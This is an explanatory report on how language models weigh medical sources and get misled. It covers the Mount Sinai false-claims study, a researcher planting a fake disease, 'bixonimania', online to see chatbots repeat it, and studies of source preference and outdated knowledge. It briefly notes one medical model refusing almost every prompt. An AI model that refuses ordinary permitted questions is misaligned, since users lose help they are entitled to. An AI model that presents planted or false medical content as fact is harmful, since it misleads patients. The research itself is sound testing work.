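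The same bad advice might appear in a forum post as "My gran swore by cold milk when her gullet was bleeding" or in a discharge note as "Oesophagitis with bleeding: cold milk PRN for symptomatic relief" (PRN means "as needed"). Neither gives any reason to think that milk helps. It is still reasonable to trust the note somewhat more, because most advice in real discharge notes is sound, but a language model can copy the style in seconds. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* (Baydili, Tasci and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "synthetic authority" for the credibility that people gain by impersonating a real clinician or inventing one. Genuine notes can contain mistakes too, and the style makes those mistakes look as reliable as the rest.

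### The Mount Sinai study

In February 2026, Mahmud Omar and colleagues at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system and medical school, published a large test of this problem in *The Lancet Digital Health*. Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) reports that the team tested 20 models and, according to other accounts, they used more than 3.4 million prompts. Mount Sinai's press release, *Can Medical AI Lie*, lists nine models and over a million prompts, perhaps because it describes an earlier stage of the work.

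The researchers used three types of text, all containing false medical claims:

- Discharge notes: real notes from a Boston hospital's database. Two physicians inserted one false recommendation into each.
- Social media posts: 140 posts that physicians chose from more than 760 on public forums, mainly Reddit.
- Vignettes: 300 short invented cases that physicians wrote and checked.

The researchers presented each text in 11 ways. According to HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren't immune to medical misinformation*, one version was neutral and each of the other ten used a different fallacy. In one, a senior clinician endorsed the claim, and in another, many people supported it. A "slippery slope" version warned that ignoring the claim could have serious consequences. The model had to decide whether the text contained false medical information, and the researchers counted a claim as accepted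 if the model judged it correct.

The table combines figures from the medical website Science-Based Medicine and from Dennstädt, in *Medical False Statements*.

| Texts | Wording of the prompt | False claims accepted |
|---|---|---|
| All three types | Neutral | 32% |
| All three types | A senior clinician endorses the claim | 35% |
| All three types | Ignoring the claim could have serious consequences | 34% |
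| All three types | Many people support the claim | about 12% |
| Discharge notes | Neutral | 46.1% |
| Social media posts | Neutral | 8.9% |

Models accepted few of the false claims in the vignettes when the wording was neutral. A simple average of the three types would therefore be below the overall figure of 32%, which mostly reflects the discharge notes. The 46% figure for discharge notes is more relevant to a hospital whose software reads only those notes.

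Results varied far more between models than between wordings. GPT-4o had the best combined score for rejecting false claims and recognising fallacies, and accepted 10.6% of the false claims. A smaller OpenAI model, gpt-oss-20B, accepted fewer but was worse at recognising fallacies. Google's small Gemma-3-4b-it accepted more than 60%. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters accepted over 45% on average, while those with more than 30 billion usually accepted less than 25%.

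University of Nebraska Medical Center's *Large language models and misinformation* notes that models trained further on medical text did worse than general ones. Such training may teach a model to trust clinical prose, although some of these models may have done worse because they are small. One medical model, MediPhi, accepted no false claims, but only because it refused to answer almost every prompt.

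### Style and content

The notes and posts contained different false claims, which may explain part of the gap between 46% for notes and 9% for posts, although Science-Based Medicine describes them as containing the same claims in different styles. Physicians made up the claims in the notes, while the posts contained rumours that were already circulating, including one about putting garlic in the rectum. Many websites debunk rumours like that, and models may have learned from them. Probably nobody has written an article refuting the advice to dissolve a laxative in hot water to activate its ingredients, which was one of the false recommendations in the notes. The gap is therefore weaker evidence than it seems for the statement by Eyal Klang, one of the study's leaders, in the Mount Sinai press release that the wording of a claim affects these models more than its accuracy does.

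The vignettes also give reason to doubt that clinical style explains most of the 46%. Physicians wrote those too, so if style had that much effect, models should have accepted many of the false claims in the vignettes as well. Style probably matters somewhat, but this comparison cannot measure how much.

To measure the effect of style, a tester should write the same claim as a discharge note and as a forum post, changing nothing else. The tester should do the same with true claims, which the Mount Sinai study lacked. Without them, a model that rejects every claim gets a perfect score, as MediPhi nearly did.

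True claims matter in these tests because trusting notes more than posts can be the right policy. Suppose a model accepts 45% of false recommendations and 95% of true ones when they appear in notes, but only 10% and 60% when they appear in posts. Suppose also that 10 in every 1,000 recommendations in real notes are wrong. If the model accepted recommendations in notes at the same rates as those in posts, it would catch three or four more of the ten errors, but it would also reject nearly 350 more sound recommendations. These numbers are invented, but errors in real notes are probably rare enough that more suspicion would likewise reject many more sound recommendations than wrong ones.

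### A senior clinician or popular opinion

A senior clinician's endorsement raised acceptance of false claims by three points, while a claim of popular support lowered it by almost 20. The models seem to have learned that phrases like "many people say" often accompany medical myths. The small increase for the clinician's endorsement is in the right direction, since clinicians are right more often than not.

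The three-point rise is hard to interpret because the two prompts also asked different questions. In Science-Based Medicine's examples, the neutral prompt asked whether the recommendation contained "any medically incorrect information", while the clinician prompt asked, "Do you consider this statement medically correct?" A model that tends to say yes would reject the claim in the first case and accept it in the second, even if it ignored the clinician. The gap between the clinician and popularity prompts is about 23 points, and that comparison is more reliable if both prompts ended with the same question.

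Even so, three points is much smaller than the 35.6 points that a physician's wrong endorsement took off the small DeepSeek model's score on exam questions. One likely reason is that Omar and colleagues told the models to look for errors. The clinician's backing made models more likely to accept false claims in notes and vignettes, but made little difference to the social media rumours, perhaps because there were already good reasons to reject those.

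The drop in acceptance when a claim has popular support may be too large. If we loosely treat the acceptance rates as degrees of belief, the fall from 32% to 12% means the models treated popular support as about three times as likely to accompany a false claim as a true one. That might be fair for miracle cures, but popular advice can also be correct, as when a mother writes that everyone in her antenatal class puts babies to sleep on their backs. A model that was less likely to accept this advice because it is popular would be under-trusting. The study cannot show whether this happens, because all its claims were false.

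These results suggest that models give more weight to credentials than to popular support, as they should. They provide less evidence about public reputation, because a crowd of unnamed people is different from a famous person. Omar and colleagues did not test appeals to a famous person, such as a podcaster with ten million listeners or a Nobel laureate, which might have raised acceptance.

### Asking models to recognise bad arguments

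The models also had to say whether each prompt contained a logical fallacy. Every model recognised the fallacy in more than 80% of the prompts that used one of the ten fallacies. But some models also reported fallacies in up to 62% of neutral prompts.

A warning from a model with a false alarm rate of 62% is very weak evidence of a fallacy. Even if the model recognised every fallacy, it would be only 1.6 times as likely to flag a text that contained one as a text that didn't. If it recognised 80% of them, the ratio would fall to 1.3. A user who saw these warnings on most ordinary medical texts would soon ignore them.

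The models accepted the claim slightly more often when a senior clinician endorsed it, although they were generally good at recognising fallacies. Some may have correctly noted the appeal to authority and still accepted the claim. That can be reasonable, because a bad argument can have a true conclusion. For example, "a senior doctor says so" is a poor argument for a weekly methotrexate dose, but the weekly dose is correct.

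HealthExec concludes that developers can train and prompt models to alert users to fallacies. The study supports this for fallacies that are obvious from the wording. It does not show that asking about fallacies makes models accept fewer false claims, because the researchers asked about them in the neutral prompts too. To find out, a tester would need to run the same prompts with and without that question and compare how many false and true claims the model accepts.

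### The invented disease

The Mount Sinai researchers placed false claims directly in the prompt, while Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a researcher at the University of Gothenburg, put hers on the internet and waited for chatbots to find them. She invented "bixonimania", the fake eye condition described at the start of the report. She told Scientific American (*This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*) that she wanted to show her students how information on the web reaches language models. She also invented a university and a scientist because she expected both to make the disease more credible, and she mentioned the disease in blog posts. She then uploaded two papers to a preprint server, where researchers post work before other experts review it.

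| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 March 2024 | The first blog post about bixonimania appears |
| 13 April 2024 | Microsoft's Copilot describes the disease as real |
| 26 April 2024 | The first fake paper appears on the preprint server |
| 6 May 2024 | The second fake paper appears |
| 27 November 2024 | A dermatology article in the journal *Cureus* cites the disease as real |
| 30 March 2026 | *Cureus* retracts the article |
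| 7 April 2026 | *Nature* reports the experiment |
| 10 April 2026 | The server withdraws the second paper |

The second paper, *Bixonimania* (2024), reads like the report of a randomised trial. It has sections on randomisation, ethics and statistics, and reports that four weeks of blue light increased eyelid pigmentation by 15%, with a p-value below 0.001 (chance alone would rarely produce such a difference). But the listed authors are Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep, and the first author's full name roughly means "lying loser". The methods section describes the participants as "made-up individuals", and one of the funders is a foundation named after Sideshow Bob, a villain in *The Simpsons*.

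The science is wrong too. The paper refers to skin types Q and Z, but the scale it uses has only six types, numbered I to VI. It describes light of 500 to 700 nanometres as blue, although most of that range is green, yellow or red. According to the table of participants, the exposed group already had much pinker eyelids than the control group at the start of the trial.

Chatbots began describing the disease within a month of the first blog post. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* reports that Copilot called it "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", Google's Gemini attributed it to too much blue light, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms fitted. Some of these answers were replies to questions that named the disease. Given such a question, a model may treat the disease as real and build a description from the user's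 wording, without having found any of the planted texts.

Other answers followed questions about symptoms, which is more worrying. But Osmanovic Thunström told Scientific American that the chatbots first suggested common causes such as conjunctivitis and allergies. They suggested bixonimania only after she ruled those out and mentioned spending a lot of time in front of screens. Most people with sore eyes would probably have received a sensible suggestion first.

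The papers' professional appearance, a common explanation for why they fooled chatbots, cannot explain Copilot's answer. To Vima's *Πάσχετε από bixonimania* (2026) dates that answer to 13 April, almost two weeks before the first paper appeared, when only blog posts were online. Osmanovic Thunström herself had doubted that a few blog posts would be enough. In Qazinform's *Scientists invent fake illness and AI spreads it as real*, Omar says that models are more likely to elaborate on false information when it resembles formal medical writing, which may still be true in general.

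The papers fooled some human experts. In *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*, Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra (2024) examined 250 patients with dark skin around the eyes, called bixonimania "an emerging form" of the condition, and cited one of the fake papers. The study appeared in *Cureus*, a peer-reviewed journal, so its reviewers missed the problem too. A chatbot searching the web could then find an article that appeared to confirm the disease independently but had only repeated the fake paper. Osmanovic Thunström thinks this made models more confident that the disease was real, which is plausible but untested.

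The server withdrew the paper by Izgubljenovic and colleagues for "fabricated and non-authentic content" after nearly two years online. OpenAI responded that its current models give safer and more accurate health information, and Google said the answers came from older models. Straight Arrow News' *The truth behind a medical condition that never existed*, citing *Nature*, reports that in 2026 the AI search engine Perplexity still described bixonimania as an emerging disease, while ChatGPT said it was probably made up or a fringe idea.

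A correct answer today would be weak evidence that a chatbot can recognise a fake paper, because a web search now finds news reports and a Wikipedia article about the hoax. Testers need to invent a new disease for each test. They can place the fake documents in a private search index that only the model being tested can reach, which also keeps them out of medical journals.

### Newer models, live search and harm

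Developers have since replaced GPT-4o and most of the other models in the Mount Sinai study. Larger models generally did better, so current ones may well accept fewer false claims. But GPT-5.4 and Grok-4.20 often gave up right answers to trivia questions when a "verified source" disagreed, so newer models can still be misled. Omar suggests in the press release that hospitals and developers use the study's texts to test each new generation of models. If they do, they should also add new texts, because models may have seen the published ones in training.

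The Mount Sinai models apparently had no search tool. With one, a model might have checked the advice about cold milk and found no support for it, or it might have found fabricated support, like the material about the invented disease bixonimania. The bixonimania case is closer to a test of live search, but it was not a controlled experiment. The published accounts quote striking answers but omit how many questions were asked, so nobody can calculate how often the chatbots treated the disease as real.

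The Mount Sinai task also differed from ordinary use because the researchers asked the models to look for errors. Hospital software more often summarises notes, and patients ask what their notes mean. Models would probably miss false recommendations at least as often when summarising a note as when checking it for errors. The researchers also required a simple verdict on each claim, so a model could not answer that cold milk was unlikely to help and that bleeding needed urgent attention.

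Neither test measured harm. The University of Nebraska Medical Center notes that the Mount Sinai study did not examine health outcomes or users' trust. Baydili and colleagues reviewed the wider research and found little evidence linking false health information from AI to lasting changes in behaviour or to clinical harm. They treat producing a false claim, spreading it, believing it, acting on it and being hurt by it as separate outcomes, because evidence for one doesn't establish the next. For example, bixonimania was an imaginary disease, but To Vima reports that Gemini's answers about it advised people to see an eye doctor, which is reasonable advice for someone whose eyes stay sore.

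False claims also vary in how dangerous they are. One recommendation in the discharge notes was to avoid citrus fruit before laboratory tests, which would do most people no harm. Some social media posts presented certain foods as equivalent to prescription blood thinners, and a patient who replaced the drug with food could have a stroke. Models accepted far fewer false claims from posts than from notes, but the posts could still have caused more harm. Testers could ask clinicians to rate the danger of each false claim before the test, then report acceptance rates separately for claims that could kill someone.

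## Finding out which sources a model prefers and cites

To count accepted false claims, a tester has to know which claims are false. A developer may also want to know something that needs no answer key, which is whose account a model tends to follow when a hospital, a newspaper and a forum user disagree. Researchers have used three methods to find out:

- Conflicting documents: the tester puts two contradictory documents in the prompt, names a source for each, and checks how the names change the answer. This isolates the effect of a source's name.
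- Forced choices: the tester asks the model which of two kinds of source it would rely on. This is quick, but a model may describe its preferences inaccurately.
- Citation audits: the tester asks ordinary questions and records which pages the product cites. This shows what users see, but the results also depend on the search engine and on what is available on the web.

### Documents that disagree

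Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, used the first method on 13 open-weight models. They used fictional people, buildings and companies so that no model could have learned the facts in training. They made 7,440 pairs of tables that differed in one detail, such as a date of birth. The sources were fictional too: government agencies, newspapers, private individuals, and social media users with names like @GrantedMortal7505.

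The model first saw both tables without sources and had to choose between the two answers. It then saw them again with a source named for each. The researchers ran every pair in both orders, because models tend to favour one position, and calculated:

*preference for a source = probability of its answer with sources named − probability of the same answer without them*

For example, suppose a model gives a birth date a probability of 0.50 when neither table has a source. If the probability rises to 0.62 when a civil registry supports that date and a social media user supports the other date, the model's preference for the registry is 12 percentage points.

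All 13 models preferred a table with a named source to one marked "No source available". Overall, they preferred government sources most, newspapers second, and private individuals and social media users least. Eleven of the models preferred both government sources and newspapers to either kind of individual. All the models also tended to favour newspapers with a larger circulation and social media users with more followers.

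Academic titles had only a weak effect, but a physician's title had a large effect on exam answers in the tests by Mammen and colleagues. This may be because a doctorate gives little reason to trust someone about the budget of an imaginary building, whereas a physician should know more medicine than a student.

It is reasonable to trust a civil registry over a stranger about a date of birth. The models' preference for accounts with many followers is harder to justify, and in medicine it could favor a famous podcaster over an obscure specialist. However, the facts in this experiment weren't medical, and the models had to choose an answer without reasoning first.

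### When a weaker source repeats itself

Schuster and colleagues then tested whether repetition could overturn the preference for government sources. One table came from a government agency, and the conflicting information came from social media in one of three forms.

| Conflicting information from social media | Average change in preference |
|---|---|
| The same table twice, from two different users | 33.9 points |
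| One table, with both users named above it | 6.2 points |
| The same table twice, from the same user | 30.0 points |

All 13 models switched to the social media answer when the table appeared twice, even if the same user had supplied both copies. They kept their preference for the government source when the table appeared once with two names.

This is nearly the opposite of what the probability calculation implies, since a second copy from the same user adds no evidence. Health websites often copy one another, so a retrieval program could easily put three versions of one press release in a prompt. A model that responded in the same way would treat them as strong support.

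Telling the models to assess credibility and ignore simple repetition helped, but in most cases it didn't restore the original order. The researchers therefore tried training a small model, Gemma-3-4B. They recorded an unchanged copy's answers to conflicts without repetition, then trained a second copy to give nearly the same answers when one of the tables appeared twice. They trained it on newspapers and private individuals and tested it on government agencies and social media users.

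The training, combined with a prompt about credibility, reduced the effect of repetition from 45.9 points to 9.6 when a government table competed with an unattributed one. The underlying preference for government also fell, from 29.6 points to 21.5. In the comparison between government and social media, the effect of repetition fell from 33.2 points to 7.2.

This remedy preserves most of a model's earlier preferences, including any bad ones, and the researchers tried it on only one small model. Developers could also remove duplicates before the model sees them, but they should keep the names of all the sources in case some checked the fact independently. One reasonable way is to list both names above a single copy, as in the second row of the table.

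### Forced choices between source types

In *Measuring the Authority Stack of AI Systems*, Lee (2026) collected 366,120 forced choices from eight models. "Authority stack" is Lee's term for a model's priorities among values, kinds of evidence and sources. Only about a third of the choices concerned sources. Lee paired each of ten source types with every other, across seven fields including medicine, law and defence. For each pair, the model had to invent a suitable dilemma and then choose a source. The table shows how often each model's top three source types won their pairings.

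| Model | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | People affected, 85.2% | Mainstream media, 68.1% | Peer-reviewed research, 65.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | International bodies, 87.0% | Government, 85.4% | Peer-reviewed research, 68.9% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | Government, 85.6% | Peer-reviewed research, 80.9% | People affected, 70.1% |
| Mimo V2 Flash | Government, 82.2% | People affected, 72.1% | International bodies, 71.3% |
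| Gemini 3 Flash Lite | Government, 78.9% | People affected, 77.0% | International bodies, 68.2% |
| GPT-5 Nano | Government, 94.6% | International bodies, 90.4% | Peer-reviewed research, 77.2% |
| Gemma 4 31B | Government, 81.2% | International bodies, 72.0% | People affected, 68.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 35B | Government, 84.3% | People affected, 79.7% | Peer-reviewed research, 67.6% |

According to the paper's text, seven models ranked government sources first, but its table shows only six. DeepSeek ranked international bodies slightly higher, and Claude Haiku ranked government sixth. Peer-reviewed research never came first. Anonymous and crowdsourced material, a category that included Wikipedia and Reddit, came last in every model, winning between 0.2% and 9.6% of its pairings.

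Ranking government above research isn't necessarily wrong, because "peer-reviewed" covers everything from one small experiment to a Cochrane review, and a good agency has read the reviews. Lee also asked about kinds of evidence, and GPT-5 Nano chose systematic reviews in 96.9% of the pairings that included them. It could rate a review very highly as evidence while preferring an agency as a source. Claude Haiku chose lived experience most often, at 77.0%. Patients' accounts are useful for learning what a side effect feels like, but they are poor evidence of whether ginkgo cures tinnitus.

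The percentages may be unreliable because each model wrote its own dilemmas. No two models answered the same questions, and a model could have written dilemmas that suited the choice it was going to make. Lee doesn't report a separate source ranking for medicine. Lee runs the organisation that sells or supplies these evaluations under a proprietary protocol, and has not released the scoring methods, so other researchers cannot fully check the results.

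### Whether stated preferences predict answers

Schuster and colleagues also asked their 13 models directly which of two sources was more credible, then compared the replies with the models' behaviour. In 139 of 195 comparisons, the models stated a stronger preference for the same source they favoured in practice. In 38, they stated the opposite preference. For example, two models followed younger people over older ones when their tables conflicted, but rated older people as more credible when asked. Stated preferences were also more similar across models than actual preferences were.

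A second experiment, reported in *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026), found a more serious mismatch between models' trust ratings and their choices. The models rated human experts as more trustworthy than algorithms, but when they had to choose one to make a prediction, they tended to choose the algorithm, even if the human expert had performed better. Smaller models were more prone to this. The main results date from mid-2024.

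A model's stated ranking of sources therefore seems to be a fair guide to its broad preferences, such as institutions over strangers, but a poor guide to finer ones. Before relying on Lee's result that a model ranks government sources first, a developer should give that model conflicting documents and see which it follows.

### Text from people and text from machines

In *Evaluation of Attribution Bias in Generator-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, Abolghasemi, Azzopardi and colleagues (2024) tested whether models favour text because a human wrote it. They gave three models questions with ten retrieved passages each, only one of which was relevant. They labelled the relevant passage as human-written and the others as written by a language model, then swapped the labels.

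On questions from the Natural Questions benchmark, the models cited the relevant passage 7 to 10 percentage points more often when it was labeled as human-written, whether or not a human had written it. The share of correct answers changed by less than three points. The labels therefore affected the models' citations much more than their answers, which is a reason not to treat citations as a record of what influenced an answer.

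In *LLMs Trust Humans More, That's a Problem!*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) put one passage in the user's message and a contradictory one in material from a database. Despite the paper's title, they labelled neither passage as human-written. Six older models were more likely to follow a wrong passage if it came from the user, in extreme cases about three times as likely. In medicine, this could lead a model to follow an old leaflet that a patient pasted in instead of a current guideline that it retrieved.

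That result seems to conflict with the trivia test by Kumar and Chopra, in which a "verified source" usually had more influence than a user who claimed expertise. But Li's users supplied a whole passage, while those in the trivia test offered only an opinion. The two studies also tested different models.

Being human doesn't seem to be enough to make a source persuasive to a model. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) reports that the same suggestion influenced models much more when the prompt attributed it to human experts than to friends or other language models. When a friend and another language model disagreed, models that changed their answer moved towards the other model's answer more often than the friend's.

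### The health pages ChatGPT cites

Jacques, Datuowei and colleagues used the third method in *Authority Signals in AI Cited Health Sources* (2026). On 11 January 2026, they put 100 common health questions to ChatGPT 5.2 Pro. They used a new account, started a separate chat for each question, and asked for sources with links. This produced 615 working citations.

| Type of source | Share of citations |
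|---|---|
| Medical institutions, such as Mayo Clinic | 30.6% |
| Government, such as the UK's National Health Service | 19.3% |
| Commercial health sites, such as Healthline | 12.4% |
| Websites of clinics and small practices | 11.9% |
| Wikipedia | 10.7% |
| Professional associations | 8.6% |
| Peer-reviewed journals | 5.7% |
| News media | 0.8% |

The researchers conclude that over 75% of the citations came from established institutions, but that figure includes Wikipedia and news media. Without those two, the share is about 64%. Wikipedia, Mayo Clinic and Cleveland Clinic together supplied about 30% of all citations.

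The small share of journals isn't surprising, since a hospital's page is usually easier to read than a trial report. But only 13.3% of the pages from medical institutions listed references, so a reader who wanted the evidence behind the advice would often have had to search for it separately.

Credentials were also hard to check, since 64.7% of the pages named no author and only 7.0% gave both a name and credentials. A page without a named author can still be sound, because hospitals and agencies often write as a team, but an assistant usually has to judge it by its publisher. Dates were a problem too, as 40.7% of the pages were from before 2020 or had no visible date.

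Some of these figures may be too pessimistic. An automated program did much of the coding, and it found references on only 80% of the journal pages, although nearly all journal articles have them. It probably missed some authors and dates as well.

The audit also covers only one product on one day. Washington and Yilma found that in 2023 ChatGPT named specific agencies mainly for questions about COVID-19 or vaccines, but by 2024 it did so for a wider range of health topics. This was an informal check by one user, but it suggests that how a product cites sources can change within a year. Other products, such as Google's AI Overviews, may cite a different mix of sites.

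### Popularity scores as a measure of reputation

Jacques and colleagues also recorded each site's Domain Authority, a 0-to-100 score from the marketing software company Moz. The score estimates how well a site will rank in search results, based largely on the links that point to it. The median for the cited pages was 89, so ChatGPT mostly cited well-known sites.

The score measures reputation on the web and can be a poor guide to medical quality. WebMD scored 94, above Mayo Clinic at 92. The mouthwash brand Listerine scored 66, the same as the Hospital for Special Surgery in New York. The researchers also used the score to classify some ambiguous sites, counting those above 45 as commercial sites and the rest as small practices. This partly guarantees that commercial sites have higher scores than small practices, so the audit cannot fairly show that they do.

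*AuthorityBench* (Yao et al., 2026) tested whether models can recognise authoritative websites. According to Papernotes' summary of the paper, the correct answers came from PageRank, a measure based on links between pages, so a model could do well by knowing which sites are popular. Popularity may still be useful, since filtering retrieved pages by authority raised the accuracy of answers by up to 14 percentage points, but this average benefit doesn't show that any particular page is reliable.

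### What an audit leaves out

An audit cannot show that ChatGPT prefers Mayo Clinic unless the tester has a record of the pages the model received but didn't cite. The search engine may have returned Mayo Clinic's pages more often, or those pages may have answered the questions better.

In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) recorded which sources 12 models chose when searching the live web for products, hotels and academic papers. The researchers compared results that met the same requirements and rotated their order so that position couldn't explain the choice. Every model still preferred some websites and avoided others.

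The researchers then compared pairs of results in which one met one requirement fewer than the other. They counted only cases where the model selected exactly one of the two. When the worse result came from a preferred site and the better one from an avoided site, the model chose the worse one a median of 68% of the time. When the better result came from the preferred site, the figure was 2%. The site's name caused part of this difference, because the model selected the same content more often when it carried a preferred site's name. The 68% figure can't be assumed to hold for medicine, but the same method would work for health pages.

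Supplying information missing from the results reduced the preference, as did a prompt warning against preconceptions about sites. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026) found in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* that simple prompts were often not enough. The two findings are compatible because a prompt can weaken a preference without removing it.

A cited page may also have contributed little to the answer. *RELIANCE* (2026) matched passages of ten or more words from GPT-4o's answers about reproductive health to websites with identical wording. The matches came mostly from health blogs, Wikipedia, news organisations and businesses selling products, and few came from Mayo Clinic or the main US association of obstetricians. Identical wording doesn't prove that the model learned a passage from a particular site. Still, citations to respectable sources are weak evidence that the answer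 came from such sources, whether or not the cited pages support it.

### An old page from a good hospital

Suppose an assistant always prefers an institution to an individual. A user asks whether drinking water with meals is bad for digestion. In this example from *AuthorityBench*, Mayo Clinic says that water causes no problems, while lifestyle blogs claim that it hinders digestion. The assistant follows Mayo Clinic and answers correctly. If it applies its rule strictly, it will follow Mayo Clinic even if five blogs have copied the same claim.

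Suppose the parent of a baby with severe eczema asks when to introduce peanuts. The search finds a 2006 hospital leaflet, still online, that advises waiting until age three. It also finds a mother's 2018 blog post that accurately quotes the 2017 US guideline. The same rule selects the leaflet, so the parent gets advice that experts abandoned years ago. Both pages are invented, but the audit suggests that ChatGPT often cites old and undated pages.

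Choosing the newest page would work here, but it would fail whenever a recent blog post was wrong. America.gov's similar rule for official pages led to an error on hepatitis B. The assistant would do better to look up the guideline the blog post names and compare it with the leaflet. Both are institutional documents with known dates, and the assistant can check whether new evidence, such as the LEAP trial, explains why the advice changed.

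A tester can extend the conflicting-documents method to cover this problem by giving the hospital's page an old date, a recent date or no date. On questions where the advice has changed, a model should rely less on the hospital's name when the page is old. If the model's answer stays the same whatever the date, it is probably relying too much on the name.

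## Measuring the cost of too little trust

An assistant's own memory can mislead it, just as an old leaflet can. Suppose a model learned from old web pages that high-risk babies should avoid peanuts until age three, and a parent pastes in the 2017 guideline. If the model repeats the old advice, it is under-trusting the guideline, which is much more likely to be right than its memory. A model also under-trusts a physician when it rejects a correction that is right. False balance can be under-trust too. For example, an answer that treats herbal remedies as a serious alternative to chemotherapy gives too little weight to the trials behind chemotherapy.

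Testers can easily miss errors caused by too little trust. If a model is wrong at baseline and still wrong after a physician endorses the right answer, the robustness rate counts that as a success because the answer hasn't changed. But a patient who gets the wrong dose is in the same danger whether the model abandoned the right dose or never accepted it.

### Outdated medical knowledge

In *Facts Fade Fast*, Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025) built two sets of questions from the summaries of Cochrane reviews. MedRevQA has 16,501 questions, each requiring the model to classify the evidence as supporting a claim, refuting it or insufficient. MedChangeQA is a subset of 512 questions on which the reviewers later changed their conclusion. In 2011, for example, reviewers found too little evidence to say whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeated urinary infections in children. By 2019 they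 had concluded that the drugs may help a little, though with more bacterial resistance.

The researchers tested eight models, the newest from January 2025, without giving them any documents. On MedChangeQA, the share of outdated answers ranged from 32.0% for OLMo 2 to 40.6% for DeepSeek V3. A model guessing at random among the three possible answers would pick the outdated one a third of the time, and only DeepSeek V3, GPT-4o and Mistral clearly exceeded that. In 237 of the 512 questions, the outdated answer was "not enough information", so a model that chose it out of caution would often seem out of date.

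The larger set gives better evidence. The average score of five models was lower for every year after 2016 than for any earlier year. According to the paper, all the models' training data ended in 2023, so a lack of recent text cannot explain a drop that began years earlier. Newer questions may be harder, but the researchers found another likely cause in OLMo 2's training data, which anyone can search. Titles of older reviews appeared there more often than titles of newer ones, probably because websites and later studies had had more time to mention them.

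The researchers then added to each prompt the summary of the top search result from PubMed, a database of medical papers. Five models' scores on MedChangeQA rose by 3 to 16 points out of 100. The best score was still only 42, perhaps partly because the top result wasn't always the latest review.

### Memory against a supplied document

A model with an outdated memory is under-trusting only if it discounts a better source in its prompt. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) was an early test of this, with 1,294 questions, 249 of them about drug doses. Six models answered each question with no document, then with a document that contained either the right answer or an altered one. Without a document, GPT-4o gave 20 mg as the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation, when the reference answer was 30 mg. It switched to 30 mg when the document gave that figure. It also accepted 45 mg from an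 altered document, but not 3, 12 or 300 mg.

When only the document was right, the six models kept their own wrong answer in 4% to 7% of cases. When only their memory was right, they adopted the document's error in 31% to 63%. Over-trust was therefore the much bigger problem, but a test containing only wrong documents would measure progress on it poorly because, as Wu and colleagues point out, a model could excel by ignoring every document.

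A fix tested in the same study shows the trade-off. It compares the model's confidence in its answers with and without the document, adjusts for models usually being more confident with one, and keeps the more confident answer. For GPT-4o, this cut the rate of adopting a document's error from 61% to about 21%, but raised the rate of keeping a wrong answer from memory from 4% to about 17%. Accuracy on the conflicts between document and memory rose from 61.5% to 75.4%, but the document was wrong in half of them. On these figures, the fix would do more harm than good if the document were right in more than about three quarters of conflicts, which is likely if the documents are current clinical guidelines.

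Newer models also tend to accept what they read. In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) gave nine models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, real trial reports with the treatment replaced by a made-up word, an unrelated medical treatment, an ordinary object or a dangerous substance. The models mostly accepted the results, even when the treatment was a SIM card or heroin. When the prompt urged scepticism, the share of "uncertain" answers was less than 13 percentage points higher for the altered reports than for the real ones. The questions asked what "these studies" showed, so the models may partly have been following instructions.

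Models seldom ignore a document in the prompt entirely in favor of what they learned in training. More often, they use only part of it, which matters when a guideline changes. *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example of outdated cancer advice. In 2024, the European urology guideline suggested considering the drug sacituzumab govitecan for urothelial cancer, which starts in the lining of the urinary tract. The 2025 edition dropped the drug after its US approval for that cancer was withdrawn.

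In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) collected 1,709 changes to guideline recommendations. They gave each old recommendation to 14 models, together with text from the new guideline. GPT-5 then judged whether each answer reflected the change, was clinically correct, and included everything that had changed. The table shows the results for four of the models.

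| Model | Reflected the change | Clinically correct | Included the whole change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0% | 91.6% | 77.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 94.1% | 84.1% | 59.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 90.8% | 80.2% | 58.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.4% | 74.0% | 50.7% |

Few of the incomplete answers repeated old advice. Qwen3-4B failed to include the whole change in 41.5% of its answers but kept outdated content in only 5.9%. It kept outdated content more often when the new guideline changed the strength or certainty of a recommendation (10.7%) than when it added a new one (3.0%). Telling the model to prioritize the updated text reduced outdated content to 4.3% but barely made the answers more complete. Most of the failures therefore seem to be omissions and misreadings, and fewer seem to come from too little trust in the updated text. The prompt also included the old recommendation, so the study doesn't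 show how often a model would repeat old advice it learned in training.

An omission can still be serious, such as leaving out which patients should not take a drug. Two clinicians checked 300 of the answers, including extra examples of some kinds of change. They found 144 incomplete and judged 61 of those clinically wrong.

### Rejecting a correct correction

Models seem less likely to follow a person's unexplained opinion than a document. In the tests by Zhu and colleagues, GPT-4o corrected few of its wrong answers when a clinician endorsed the right one without giving reasons.

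One reason may be that models stay too close to an earlier estimate. *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (Zeng and Zhang, 2026) asked models to estimate the chance that an intensive care patient would need a ventilator within 24 hours. One experiment kept the patient's current measurements the same and changed only an invented earlier estimate attributed to the model. Raising that estimate from 10% to 90% raised the new one by 26 percentage points.

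The researchers also found that strong evidence that a patient was getting worse raised the main model's estimate by 45 points, while equally strong evidence of improvement lowered it by only 26. Some of the gap arose because low estimates have less room to fall, but a difference remained after the researchers allowed for this. A model like this one, Qwen3-8B, could adjust its estimate too little when a doctor reports that a patient is recovering.

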